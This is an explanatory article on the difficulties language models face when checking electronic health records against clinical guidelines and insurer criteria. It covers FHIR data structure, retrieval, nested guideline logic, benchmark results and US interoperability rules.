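# Why clinical guidelines and electronic health records are hard inputs for language models

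## Checking a patient record against a guideline criterion

Checking a patient record against a clinical guideline means deciding, for each criterion in the guideline, whether the record shows that the patient meets it. Insurers do this before they agree to pay for a treatment, research staff do it to find patients for a trial, and hospitals do it to measure the quality of their care. Nurses, physicians and research coordinators have long done this work by reading the chart. Hospitals, insurers and researchers now want language models to do part of it.

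### The record

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital file of a patient's care. Part of it is structured fields with fixed meanings, such as a date of birth or a drug dose. The rest is free text, such as a clinician's notes after a visit, a radiologist's report or a discharge letter. The structured part can be detailed. The *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), a summary of a US rule on record software from the health technology association HIMSS, lists separate elements for a medication's dose, unit, indication (the reason for giving it) and fill status, and for the dates a health problem was diagnosed and resolved. Clinicians leave many such fields blank, and some facts appear only in the notes. Below, "entry" means any single item in the record, structured or free text.

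Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), developed by the standards organization Health Level Seven, is the standard format and interface for exchanging these records. In FHIR, a record is a collection of resources, each with a type. An Observation holds a measurement or test result, a Condition holds a diagnosis, and a MedicationRequest holds a drug order. The Observation for a blood test result has a code for the test, a value, a unit, a date and a status, such as final or entered in error. It links to a separate Patient resource, which holds the patient's name and date of birth.

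These links make the record a graph. *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025), a test set of 2,931 clinical questions about real, de-identified hospital patients, contrasts this structure with the flat tables of a traditional database. A program working with FHIR often has to follow several links to answer one question.

The code for the test comes from a code system, a controlled list of identifiers for clinical concepts. One concept often has several codes, so a rule usually refers to a value set, the list of codes for that concept.

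### The guideline, and who checks it

A clinical guideline is a document in which a professional society or health authority recommends how to care for patients with a given condition. An insurer's coverage policy sets out when the insurer will pay, but its text has much the same structure. Both consist largely of criteria, each a condition that the patient's record must or must not satisfy. Guideline writers join criteria with "and" and "or", nest them inside one another and attach exceptions. A guideline written as branching conditions that end in recommendations is called a guideline tree, and one rewritten as rules that a computer can run on patient data is called an executable guideline.

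Criteria often look simpler than they are. A physician can easily understand "adults with poorly controlled asthma", but few records have a field for "poorly controlled". Someone has to decide which symptoms, prescriptions or emergency visits count as poor control, and over what period.

In the United States, the most contentious use of such checks is prior authorization, in which an insurer reviews whether a service meets its criteria before treatment. *Prior authorization denials vary widely among insurers, first-of-its-kind data shows* (Hughes, 2026) reports an analysis by the health policy organization KFF in which insurers' denial rates for 2025 ranged from 2% to 25%. These rates alone don't show how many denials were correct, because insurers may require authorization for different services and receive different requests. They do suggest how much decisions can depend on the criteria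 and on the people or software applying them.

Clinical trial staff screen patient records against a longer list, made up of inclusion criteria, which a participant must meet, and exclusion criteria, which rule a participant out. A quality audit looks at patients who have already had their care and measures what share of those who qualified for a recommended treatment or test received it. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, pays hospitals partly on such measures. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) noted progress toward digital quality measurement with FHIR in the Medicare hospital payment rule for fiscal year 2026.

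A reviewer who wrongly finds a criterion unmet may delay a patient's treatment in prior authorization, while the same mistake in trial screening loses the researchers a possible participant. Wrongly deciding that an exclusion criterion does not apply can put a trial participant in danger.

### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and generates new text one token (a short word, a piece of a longer word or a punctuation mark) at a time. It is useful here because it can process a clinician's prose and a coded laboratory result together, while an ordinary database query handles only the coded result.

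A language model's context window is the amount of text, counted in tokens, that it can read at once. The instructions, the criterion, the record entries and anything else the model needs beyond what it learned in training must all fit in that window. A whole hospital record often does not fit (those in FHIR-AgentBench average about 3 million tokens), so a step called retrieval selects which entries the model will read before it answers.

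Two measures describe how well retrieval works. Let *R* be the set of entries that are relevant to a question and *R̂* the set that the system retrieves. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|\hat{R}|} \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|\hat{R} \cap R|}{|R|}$$

Retrieval precision is the share of retrieved entries that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant entries that the system retrieves. Suppose a chart has five entries relevant to a criterion, and a system returns twenty entries, including four of those five. Its precision is 4/20, or 20%, and its recall is 4/5, or 80%. Low precision fills the context window with irrelevant entries that can distract the model. Low recall is usually worse for this task, because the fifth entry may overturn the other four, and the model cannot tell from its input that an entry is missing.

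The formulas break down when a set is empty, which happens often in medicine. About 24% of the questions in FHIR-AgentBench have no matching data in the patient's record. Lee and colleagues therefore added conventions. If nothing is relevant and the system retrieves nothing, both measures are 1. If nothing is relevant but the system retrieves something, precision is 0 and the case is left out of the recall average. If relevant entries exist but the system retrieves nothing, recall is 0 and the case is left out of the precision average. A system that never retrieved anything would therefore score 100% for precision and about 24% for recall, so neither score is very informative alone.

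An agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools such as searches or code. The agents that Lee and colleagues built show what this amounts to in practice. One tool lets the model write a query in FHIR's own syntax, for example:

`Observation?patient=XXX&code=YYY&date=geZZZ`

This query requests every Observation for patient XXX that has the code YYY and a date of ZZZ or later. It can be very exact, but the model has to know the syntax and the right code. A second tool fetches all resources of one type for a patient, or a single resource by its identifier. It is easier for the model to use but returns far more than the question needs. A third tool runs Python code that the model writes, which is useful for tasks like counting days or picking the latest of forty results. Some of the agents had to retrieve and answer in a single pass, while others could read the results and search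 again before answering.

### Four evidence states

Once the model has the entries, it has to judge what they show. "Yes" and "no" are too coarse, since a record can fail to show that something is true without showing that it is false. Four evidence states cover the possibilities, and the table illustrates them with the claim that a patient is allergic to penicillin.

| Evidence state | Meaning | Example |
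|---|---|---|
| Supported | The entries establish that the claim is true | A physician recorded hives and swelling after a dose |
| Refuted | The entries establish that the claim is false | An allergist recorded a negative skin test, then a full dose with no reaction |
| Insufficient evidence | The entries do not settle the claim either way | Nobody recorded anything about penicillin |
| Conflicting evidence | Some entries support the claim, others refute it, and nothing in the record resolves the disagreement | The allergy list includes penicillin, and a later admission form has "no known drug allergies" |

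The state describes the claim, and a criterion may require the claim to be false. If a trial excludes people with a penicillin allergy, a patient fails the criterion when the record supports the claim that they have the allergy and passes when the record refutes it. If the evidence is insufficient or conflicting, the patient has neither passed nor failed, however the criterion is worded.

For such patients, the appropriate response may be to abstain, which means declining to give a definite answer because the record does not settle the question. A system that can only output "met" or "not met" has to guess, and readers cannot tell which of its answers are guesses and which are supported by the record.

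### US rules on FHIR access

A tool that depends on one hospital's private database layout needs rework before it can run at another. FHIR offers a common layout, and it matters now because US regulators have been making it the standard way for record software vendors and insurers to provide access to health data.

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the federal certification program for EHR products, sets the software rules. ONC (2020) adopted a certification criterion that requires a standardized FHIR application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data from another. The API must cover both single patients and groups of patients, and it is limited to reading data. Developers of certified products had until December 31, 2022 to supply it to their customers, according to ONC's *On the Road to Cures Update*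 (2022). Certification is voluntary, according to ONC's *HL7 FHIR API Criterion at § 170.315(g)(10)*, but the incentives to certify are strong. For example, Medicare's measure of electronic prior authorization counts only requests that use data from certified software.

In October 2026 ONC cut 14 criteria from its certification program and revised seven, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*. In the rule itself, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it is removing older criteria that do not use FHIR so that it can build future requirements on FHIR interfaces, and that it wants those interfaces to do more than read data. It also mentions combining FHIR with the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting applications to language models. Most of the rule takes effect in late December 2026.

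Insurers answer to a different agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Its main rule on the subject, summarized in CMS (2024), covers Medicare Advantage plans (private plans that provide Medicare benefits), state Medicaid and children's health insurance programs, their managed care plans, and insurers that sell plans on the federal exchanges. It does not cover employer plans. Since January 1, 2026, the covered payers have had to give a specific reason for each denial. All but the exchange insurers must also answer urgent requests within 72 hours and standard ones within seven calendar days.

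Payers must generally comply with the FHIR part of the rule by January 1, 2027, though exact dates vary by type of payer. A CMS rule from May 2020 had already required payers to give patients access to their data through a FHIR interface. By the new deadline, payers must add information about prior authorizations to that interface and offer three more interfaces, one for clinicians, one for other insurers and one for prior authorization itself. The Prior Authorization API lets a clinician's software check whether a service needs authorization, find out what documentation the payer requires, and send the request. The payer then approves the request, denies it with a specific reason, or asks for more information. The third option is useful for automated checking because it gives a system a legitimate response when the evidence is insufficient or conflicting.

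The 2024 rule does not cover drugs, so none of this applies to them yet. In April, CMS (2026) proposed including them from October 1, 2027. Drugs under a medical benefit, typically those that a clinician administers, would go through the same FHIR interface, while drugs under a pharmacy benefit would use three existing pharmacy data standards. The comment period closed on June 15, and CMS does not appear to have issued a final rule on the drug requirements. ONC (2026) has adopted one part of the proposal, updated FHIR specifications for prior authorization, effective October 1, 2026.

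TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) describes a November survey by the Workgroup for Electronic Data Interchange, an industry body, in which only one payer in ten was completely ready and 17% had not begun. Fewer than a tenth of providers had fully implemented the interfaces, though the rule does not require them to. CMS had planned for hospitals to start reporting on electronic prior authorization in 2027, but according to HIT Consultant (2026), that measure is now an optional bonus for 2027 and becomes mandatory in 2028.

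The rules govern how data move and how quickly a payer must reply. Deciding whether a record satisfies a criterion still requires judgement, which can be difficult even in a small case.

### An invented policy and chart

Suppose an insurer will approve a certain diabetes drug if the patient has:

- (A) type 2 diabetes, and
- (B) an HbA1c of at least 7.5% in the last 90 days, and
- (C) either 90 days of metformin or an eGFR below 30, and
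- (D) no history of medullary thyroid carcinoma.

HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. Metformin is a common first drug for type 2 diabetes. The estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) measures how well the kidneys filter blood. Physicians avoid metformin when eGFR is below 30, so the policy offers an eGFR below 30 as an alternative criterion. Medullary thyroid carcinoma is a rare cancer that rules out some newer diabetes drugs.

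A physician requests the drug for a patient. On the day of the request, the patient's chart holds:

- a diabetes diagnosis;
- an HbA1c of 7.9% from 60 days ago, under a code that only the local laboratory uses;
- an HbA1c of 7.1% from 200 days ago, under a code from LOINC, an international code system for laboratory tests;
- a metformin order from 14 months ago, with the status "active";
- a note in which a clinician wrote that the patient stopped metformin after two weeks.

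The chart has no eGFR from the past year and no entry of any kind about thyroid cancer.

A person could read all of this in a minute, but no entry is labeled as relating to A, B, C or D. The reviewer, human or machine, must also judge the points that no entry addresses.

### From guideline text to decision

Getting from the policy's wording to an answer takes eight steps. A mistake in an early step carries into the later ones, so a model that picks the wrong entry may read it perfectly and still give the wrong answer.

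1. Read the guideline and work out its structure: which conditions must all hold, which are alternatives, and which exceptions override them.
2. Rewrite each criterion as a rule precise enough to test, with its threshold, its time window and the date from which the window counts.
3. Identify the types of resource that could hold the fact in question, and follow the references between them.
4. Match the clinical concept in the rule to the codes in the record, including local ones.
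5. Retrieve the entries that bear on the criterion, from the notes as well as the structured fields.
6. Decide what it means when an expected entry is missing.
7. Weigh any entries that disagree, and assign the claim one of the four evidence states.
8. Combine the results for all the criteria, following the structure from the first step, and then approve, refuse or ask for the information that would settle the matter.

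## Reading nested guidelines

In a clinical recommendation, words such as "and", "either", "any of" and "unless" determine how the criteria combine. Each word governs a stretch of text, which logicians call its scope, that can run for a line or for several pages. A model can read every criterion correctly but get one scope wrong, and so apply a different rule from the one in the guideline.

### How conditions nest

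The invented diabetes policy is simple by the standards of real ones. Write C₁ for 90 days of metformin and C₂ for an eGFR below 30, with ∧ for "and" and ∨ for "or". The insurer approves the drug when this holds:

$$A \land B \land (C_1 \lor C_2) \land D$$

The parentheses do the work of the word "either". Drop them and, by the usual convention that "and" binds more tightly than "or", the rule turns into

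$$(A \land B \land C_1) \lor (C_2 \land D)$$

Under this version, anyone with badly impaired kidneys and no history of the thyroid cancer qualifies for a diabetes drug, even without diabetes. A patient who qualifies through the metformin criterion no longer has to meet the thyroid criterion.

Guidelines often print such groups as bulleted lists, which are easy to read but can hide whether every item is required or just one. *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (Lewis, Thio and colleagues, 2025) reproduces two examples from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), the main guideline body in the UK. In the first, clinicians should consider dissolving a clot in a deep vein through a catheter for people who meet all four conditions: symptoms for less than 14 days, good functional status, a life expectancy of at least a year and a low risk of bleeding. The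 second lists factors that make a newborn more likely to develop serious jaundice, such as birth before 38 weeks or a sibling who needed light treatment, and any one of them is enough. The two bulleted lists look much the same except for the line above them, which includes "who have" in the first and "any of the following" in the second.

"At least two of X, Y and Z" falls between these cases. It can be written with "and" and "or" as (X ∧ Y) ∨ (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ Z), but "at least four of eleven" expands to 330 combinations. Counting the items that hold and comparing the total with the threshold is much simpler, and the rule languages in the next section can do this directly.

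Exceptions reverse a result the reader has already reached, and guideline writers often put them in footnotes. Suppose a footnote to C in the diabetes policy exempted patients who stopped metformin because of side effects from completing 90 days. In the invented chart, the patient stopped after two weeks, and the clinician's note gives no reason. The metformin option fails under the main text, which doesn't mention reasons for stopping, but with the footnote the reviewer has to find out why the patient stopped.

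It can also be unclear what a time limit applies to. In "an HbA1c of at least 7.5% and an eGFR below 30 in the last 90 days", the 90 days may cover both tests or only the second. Cross-references send the reader to another section or guideline for a definition or for the recommendation itself. Tables and flowcharts express part of the logic through layout. A dose in a table means little without its row and column headings. The arrows in a flowchart show which condition leads where, but software that extracts text from a PDF can keep the words in the boxes and lose the arrows.

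### Cutting the text into passages

A single guideline usually fits in a current model's context window, but the 300 NICE guidelines that Lewis and colleagues worked with total almost 3 million words, an average of 9,611 each. A system that answers questions on any of them has to find the relevant part first, so developers split the documents into passages, often of a few hundred words, and give the model only those that best match the question.

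Suppose the software cuts the diabetes policy in the middle of criterion C:

- Passage 1: "(A) type 2 diabetes, and (B) an HbA1c of at least 7.5% in the last 90 days, and (C) either 90 days of metformin"
- Passage 2: "or an eGFR below 30, and (D) no history of medullary thyroid carcinoma"

In passage 1 alone, metformin is the only way to meet C. A model that receives only this passage will probably reject a patient with an eGFR of 25, even though the insurer wrote the alternative for such patients. It may also approve a patient who has had medullary thyroid carcinoma, because the passage doesn't mention the disease. Passage 2 alone makes severe kidney disease look like a requirement. The unfinished "either" hints that text is missing. If the cut had come a few words later, after the eGFR, the model would still be missing D but would not have that hint.

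Exceptions are even easier to lose, because they often come well after the rule. The metformin footnote would probably end up in a separate passage about side effects, whose wording has little in common with a question about who qualifies for the drug.

To avoid bad cuts, the NICE system's developers started from NICE's own structured files, which preserve headings, lists and tables, and split each guideline at its main headings. They divided any section longer than 600 tokens at a subheading or paragraph break, repeating 50 tokens on both sides of the break, and merged sections shorter than 200 tokens with their neighbors. This produced 10,195 passages. Repeating 50 tokens would repair the cut in the diabetes policy, but it would not reconnect a rule to an exception two pages away.

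Lewis and colleagues searched the passages by combining keyword matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and let software compare texts that use different words. A second model, called a reranker, then compared each leading candidate with the question and reordered the candidates. On 7,901 test questions, the full system ranked the right passage first 81% of the time and in the top ten 99.1% of the time. Keyword matching alone ranked it first 48% of the time.

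Those are good figures for a narrow task. A small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano, wrote each test question from a single passage, and the system succeeded if it found that passage again. The test therefore has no questions that need two passages, such as a recommendation and the exception that overrides it. It also doesn't measure whether a model can interpret the passage once it is found. One of the paper's examples asks whether to consider the catheter treatment for someone who has had symptoms for the past month. The relevant passage matches the question almost perfectly, but the answer is no because a month is longer than the 14-day limit.

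Lewis and colleagues also tested the answers on 70 hand-compiled questions. Seven clinicians from the National Health Service gave GPT-4.1 an average accuracy of 98.7% when it had the retrieved passages. On average, each clinician marked one of GPT-4.1's answers as unsafe and three of o4-mini's. Both models date from 2025 and have since been superseded. An automated measure called faithfulness, which checks whether the supplied text supports the claims in an answer, rose from about 35% to 99.5% for o4-mini once the model had the passages. However, an answer that repeats a rule correctly but omits an exception in an unretrieved passage still counts as perfectly faithful.

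*Optimization of hepatological clinical guidelines interpretation by large language models* (Kresevic et al., 2024) tested a language model on guidelines for chronic hepatitis C. Accuracy rose from 43% to 99% when a system both supplied the guideline and reformatted it, so the two figures do not separate the effect of the format from the effect of having the guideline at all. The study also covered only one disease and used a model from an earlier generation. Its result is best read as evidence that developers should clean up a guideline's layout before attributing errors to the model.

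### Following a whole guideline

Giving the model the complete guideline avoids the cuts, but plenty of errors remain. The largest test of this is MEGA-CDP, a benchmark that Chen, Jiang and colleagues describe in *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (August 2026). They collected 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines from 2020 to 2025 and had GPT-5.2 convert each into a tree of yes/no questions about the patient, with a recommendation at the end of every branch. Each route from the top of a tree to a recommendation is one clinical decision pathway. The guidelines yielded 42,353 pathways, with a median of six decisions and a maximum of 62. For each pathway, GPT-5.2 then invented a patient whose details lead to that recommendation.

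The researchers tested 16 models on 7,458 of these cases, drawn from 440 guidelines. Every model had the guideline text. In the single-turn setting, the model also had the full case description and had to write out its steps and final decision. In the multi-turn setting, it started without the patient's details and had to ask for them one question at a time. This is closer to reviewing a chart, where the reader has to decide what to look for.

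The benchmark scores the final decision as right or wrong, and separately scores the route. For the route, another model, GPT-5.4 Mini, compares every step the tested model took with every step in the reference pathway and gives each pair a consistency score *s* between 0 and 1. The distance between reference step *i* and model step *j* is then

$$d_{ij} = 1 - s_{ij}$$

A method called dynamic time warping lines up the two sequences. It keeps both in order, lets one step match several, and picks the alignment with the lowest total distance. If that alignment has *K* matched pairs, the pathway consistency cost (PCC) is their average distance:

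$$\text{PCC} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} d_{i_k j_k}$$

A PCC of 0 means the model followed the reference exactly, and higher values are worse. For example, the diabetes policy could be treated as a reference pathway with four steps, A, B, C and D, where matching steps score 1 and all other pairs score 0. A model that checks A, B and D but omits C has one bad match out of four, so its PCC is 25%.

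| Model | PCC, single-turn | Accuracy, single-turn | PCC, multi-turn | Accuracy, multi-turn | Dialogues completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.4% | 75.4% | 55.9% | 45.4% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 28.4% | 63.1% | 67.4% | 23.7% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 44.6% | 65.1% | 65.3% | 28.7% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 41.2% | 75.8% | 63.7% | 26.6% | 95.4% |

The single-turn accuracies are more surprising. The model has the guideline and a short description that contains every fact it needs and no contradictions, yet the best of the 16 models still gets about one case in four wrong. In the multi-turn setting, accuracy fell by 40.5 percentage points on average. Some of that drop came from models failing to keep to the required dialogue format. GPT-5.4, for example, completed only three quarters of its dialogues. But even if every unfinished dialogue counted as an error,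 its accuracy in the finished ones would be only about 32%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed nearly all of its dialogues and still dropped from 75.4% to 45.4%, so it mostly had trouble choosing questions and using the answers.

GPT-5.4 had the best single-turn PCC of any model, yet it got 37% of the decisions wrong. This is possible because PCC weights every step equally, while one wrong step can change the outcome. On a pathway with six decisions, a model that gets five steps exactly right and misjudges the sixth has a PCC of about 17%, well below GPT-5.4's average, and may well reach the wrong recommendation. The gap between PCC and decision accuracy can be even wider in the multi-turn setting, where the benchmark treats the model's questions as its pathway. A model could ask exactly the right questions, misapply the last answer and still have a perfect PCC.

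Conversely, a model can reach the right answer while skipping a condition that makes no difference for the patient in question. Two versions of one Qwen model, with and without extended reasoning, both had a single-turn accuracy of 63.0%, but their PCCs were 50.2% and 34.3%. A right answer that skips a criterion is only partly useful to a reviewer who has to justify a denial criterion by criterion.

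PCC has its own weakness, which comes from how Chen and colleagues built the trees. They instructed GPT-5.2 to give each question a single clinical variable and to split compound conditions into a sequence of questions, so "A and B" became "A?" followed by "B?". The order within such a group is arbitrary, but PCC penalizes departures from it. If a model checks the diabetes policy in the order A, C, B, D, its PCC is 40% or 50%, depending on how the software breaks a tie between alignments. Swapping two criteria therefore lowers the score more than omitting one, even though the swap doesn't change who qualifies. The trees also obscure counting rules. As a yes/no tree, "at least two of three" has six separate routes, three of which end in "met", and no question in the tree shows that the guideline requires a count. PCC is still a reasonable guide to how people judge a pathway. It agreed with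 human preferences in 90% of 200 comparisons, about as often as the two human annotators agreed with each other.

The test is also easier than working with real guidelines and records. Chen and colleagues left out guidelines that consist mainly of flowcharts or diagrams, so the scores are weak evidence of how well models read content that depends on arrows. GPT-5.2 generated the fictional patients from the pathways, so each description contains the relevant facts in tidy form. A language model and human reviewers checked pathways and cases from 500 guidelines and found problems in fewer than 1% of either, so widespread errors in the reference answers are unlikely to explain the low accuracy. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better.

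### Cancer guidelines as trees

MEGA-CDP left out flowcharts, the usual format for cancer guidelines in the United States. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network (NCCN), an alliance of cancer centers, publishes its recommendations largely as branching diagrams, and three benchmarks use them.

For *MedGUIDE*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) converted 55 NCCN decision trees for 17 cancers into JSON, a text format that makes nesting explicit. Language models wrote a patient description for each path through a tree, and the answer choices were all of that tree's endpoints. The researchers filtered 16,000 questions for quality and kept 7,747. In the first part of the test, the 25 models were not given the guideline, so their scores reflect both memory and reasoning. GPT-4.1 did best, at 64.4%.

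The researchers then put the relevant tree into the prompt for 17 of the models. Most improved, and the highest score rose to 78.3%. In one case, a 16-year-old with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, had lung tumors that disappeared completely after treatment. The guideline has separate branches for partial and complete responses in the lungs. Without the tree, GPT-4.1 chose to continue chemotherapy. Its justification mentioned the complete response but described whole-lung radiation as too toxic, contrary to the guideline. With the tree, it followed the complete-response branch and chose to consider whole-lung radiation.

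Even so, the best model got more than one question in five wrong when given a clean, explicit tree. The researchers had already removed the layout, so it cannot be the cause. Some of the errors may be due to the questions themselves. The researchers filtered these for clinical quality using a model trained on six annotators' ratings of 500 questions. They call the annotators medical experts, but all six were in their twenties, and the only one listed at a medical school was a third-year student. The researchers discarded trees with loops or unclear endpoints, so the test left out some of the features that make real guidelines hard to follow. The tested models date from 2025 or earlier and have been superseded.

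Medical training does not seem to replace the ability to follow a structure. Specialized medical models did badly in MedGUIDE, though Li and colleagues suspect the cause was the older general models they were built on. MEGA-CDP includes a more recent medical model, Baichuan-M3-235B, built on Qwen3-235B. It was less accurate than Qwen3-235B when it had the full case (66.7% against 75.8%) but more accurate when it had to ask questions (35.1% against 26.6%).

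*CancerGUIDE* (Unell, Codella and colleagues, 2025) uses real patients instead of invented ones. Thirteen paid physicians, nearly all board-certified oncologists, traced 121 patients with non-small cell lung cancer through the NCCN guideline, taking about 46 minutes per patient. Each patient's notes averaged almost 55,000 characters, and the physicians' paths ended in 48 different treatments. A language model had turned the guideline into a tree with 3,302 nodes.

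The best models, GPT-5 and o3, matched the oncologists' final treatment in 36.4% of cases. GPT-5 also had the highest path overlap, at 48.3%. Path overlap is the number of nodes that two paths share, divided by the number that appear in either, so unlike PCC it ignores order. The models had particular trouble working out the stage of the tumor and recognizing when a patient's care had departed from the guideline.

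These scores are far below MedGUIDE's 78.3%, but the tasks were very different. Here the models had to work with real notes instead of short summaries and thousands of nodes instead of one small tree, and they had no list of answers to choose from. Two oncologists independently annotated 11 of the cases and chose the same treatment in 64%, so a model that always matched one of them would agree with that oncologist more often than the other did. After discussion, two cases were excluded because the oncologists disagreed about whether past care had complied with the guideline. Their original choices matched in seven of the remaining nine.

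The tree is another source of doubt, because no clinician checked it. It has 3,302 nodes and 3,301 links, as a pure tree would, so no two branches can lead to the same node. Where several branches of a guideline arrive at the same page, a pure tree has to either copy the page or drop a connection. Some mismatches between model and oncologist may therefore come from converting the guideline into a tree. The newest model in the study is GPT-5, which has since been superseded.

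In *CancerGUIDE*, Unell and colleagues ran each model ten times per patient and found that, for most models, consistent answers were more often right. A simple classifier that used agreement within and between models separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.804, meaning that it would rank a random right answer above a random wrong one about 80% of the time. The weakest model raised that average somewhat because its errors were easy to spot. A hospital could use such a signal to decide which cases a person should review first.

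### Choosing the right pathway

A guideline tree is useful only if it is the right one for the patient. Choosing the tree looked easy in MedGUIDE, where a small model picked correctly from a patient description 98% of the time. It seems much harder when the guideline requires a patient to switch pathways partway through care. For example, a woman under treatment for breast cancer who develops brain metastases has to move from the section on drug treatment to the one on central nervous system metastases.

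Such moves are one focus of the Oncology Decision Boundary Benchmark, which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*. Of its 2,005 items, 1,586 come from the NCCN guidelines as of March 2026 and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. The researchers tested nine models released between June 2025 and April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best on the guideline items, at 37.2%. There were 845 items, or 42% of the total, that none of the models fully solved.

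The pattern within the guideline items is more informative than the total:

| Type of item | Number of items | Best model's score | Solved by no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options within one pathway | 920 | 49.7% | 21.7% |
| Missing information | 348 | 24.1% | 47.4% |
| Choosing a pathway at the start | 110 | 19.1% | 64.5% |
| Moving to another section of the same guideline | 136 | 14.0% | 77.2% |

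Cross-references appear to be where these models are weakest. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models lack the judgement to decide which framework applies before they reason within it. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. A fixed program scored the answers, partly by how many words they shared with the reference, and it gave all nine models partial credit in 481 of the 845 unsolved items. Most of that credit was for very little relevant content. Still, when the two oncologists who checked a sample disagreed with the program, it was over whether an answer was partly or fully correct. In six of the nine items that every model got completely wrong, the researchers classify the failure as an "ambiguous routing target", which could describe the question as well as the answer. It is also unclear whether the models had access to the guideline text,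 so some failures may be due to poor recall.

The reference answer for each colorectal case is the treatment that the physician in the published report gave, and physicians tend to publish unusual cases. A model could therefore follow the guideline exactly and be marked wrong. This is one reason why 66% of these cases were not solved by any model, compared with 36% of the guideline items.

Some models also commit to an action too early. The researchers counted 1,337 of the 1,586 guideline items as cases where the right response was to ask for more information, although elsewhere they describe the largest group of these as choices between permitted treatments. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed too early in about 21% of guideline items, whereas the other seven models did so in 4% to 8%. Committing early did not raise either model's overall score. In prior authorization, where a payer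 may reply by asking for more information, a model that commits too early would approve or deny a request without justification.

### When guidelines change or disagree

Guideline bodies revise their recommendations as evidence accumulates, and recommendations differ between regions. Chen and colleagues give this as a reason to supply the guideline with each case instead of relying on what a model learned in training. The model may have learned several editions without any indication of which is current.

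Suppose the insurer raises the HbA1c threshold in the diabetes policy from 7.5% to 8.0%. The patient's result of 7.9% passes under the old text and fails under the new one. Prior authorization normally uses the policy in force on the date of the request, while a quality auditor reviewing last year's care needs last year's edition. A search system that holds both editions is likely to confuse them, since the two passages differ by a single number and match any question roughly equally well. Developers have to store an edition and an effective date with every passage and filter on them before the search begins.

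Keeping the text current takes continuing work. Lewis and colleagues downloaded their NICE guidelines on July 16, 2025, and anything NICE has changed since then is missing until somebody rebuilds the collection. They also used only 300 of the 2,164 documents available. The documents they left out include NICE's technology appraisals, which often determine whether the National Health Service can use a new drug, so when a guideline refers to one of these, the appraisal isn't in the collection. Zhang and colleagues made their process repeatable, so it can produce a new set of test items from each new edition of an NCCN guideline. But a language model performs five of the eight stages, and it could misread a footnote each time it processes a new edition.

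NCCN recommendations reflect practice in the United States, and those of NICE or the European and Chinese oncology societies can differ for the same patient. Careful reading cannot settle such a disagreement, so someone has to specify which guideline and which edition the review should follow. If an insurer's policy refers only to "current guidelines", the reviewer has to choose both.

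## Converting guidelines into executable rules

A model that rereads the guideline for every patient can misread it each time. The alternative is to translate the text into rules once, have experts check the translation, and let an ordinary program run the rules on each record. Clinicians and programmers have been writing such rules by hand for more than thirty years, and language models can now write much of the first draft.

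### Rule languages

Arden Syntax, the oldest of the well-known rule languages, encodes each decision as a separate module. The module specifies the event that triggers it, the data it needs, the logic and the resulting action, such as an alert when a new potassium result is dangerously high. Two later languages describe whole guidelines. In the Guideline Interchange Format (GLIF), a guideline is a flowchart of decisions and actions, and a step can contain another flowchart. In PROforma, a guideline is a set of tasks (plans, decisions, actions and requests for information), and a decision can list arguments for and against each option.

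Clinical Quality Language (CQL), from the organization behind FHIR, expresses criteria as queries on a patient's data. Software compiles the CQL into a form a rule engine can run (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026, *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*). CQL can count how many criteria a patient meets, so a rule such as "at least four of eleven" takes a single expression.

Translating guidelines by hand stayed slow because it requires people who understand the medicine, the rule language and the local records. Shivers, Amlung and colleagues (2021), in *Enhancing narrative clinical guidance with computer-readable artifacts*, wrote World Health Organization recommendations in FHIR form and concluded that clinicians still had to validate the result before use. *PathWISE* (2026) cites CAREPATH, a European project on care for older patients with dementia and other conditions, in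 which experts had to write 296 rules together.

In *Implementing Taiwan National Health Insurance Quality Indicators as Clinical Quality Language*, Chen, Pei and colleagues (2026) wrote CQL for 39 measures of hospital quality. They could not represent every official requirement, so they changed some denominators, widened some drug classes and left out some exclusions. They also lost time to an invisible marker at the start of a file, which made the compiler produce nothing while reporting success. For 20 of the measures, they ran the CQL and a separately written Python program on the records of 88 patients, and the totals matched every time. This is good evidence that the CQL computes the adapted measures as intended, but it doesn't show that they match the official definitions, because both programs used the same adaptations.

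Early attempts to write these rules with language models failed on basic syntax. In *Using Large Language Models for Generating Smart Contracts for Health Insurance* (2024), the generated Clinical Quality Language (CQL) had wrong keywords and lacked the definitions that connect a rule to medical codes, probably because models had few public examples of CQL to learn from.

### Extracting the criteria

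A more modest use of a language model is to list a guideline's criteria and leave the rule-writing to people. In *Zero-shot learning to extract assessment criteria and medical services* (2024), Luo, Tahabi and colleagues tested this on 24 guidelines from the US Preventive Services Task Force. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, all since superseded, to extract details such as age range, medical history, family history, social risk factors and recommended tests.

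For nine of the 24 guidelines, at least one model extracted everything. When the researchers scored answers by similarity of meaning, PaLM 2 averaged 72%, GPT-3.5 68% and GPT-4 56%. The models took 7 to 22 seconds per guideline, compared with about 45 minutes for a human annotator.

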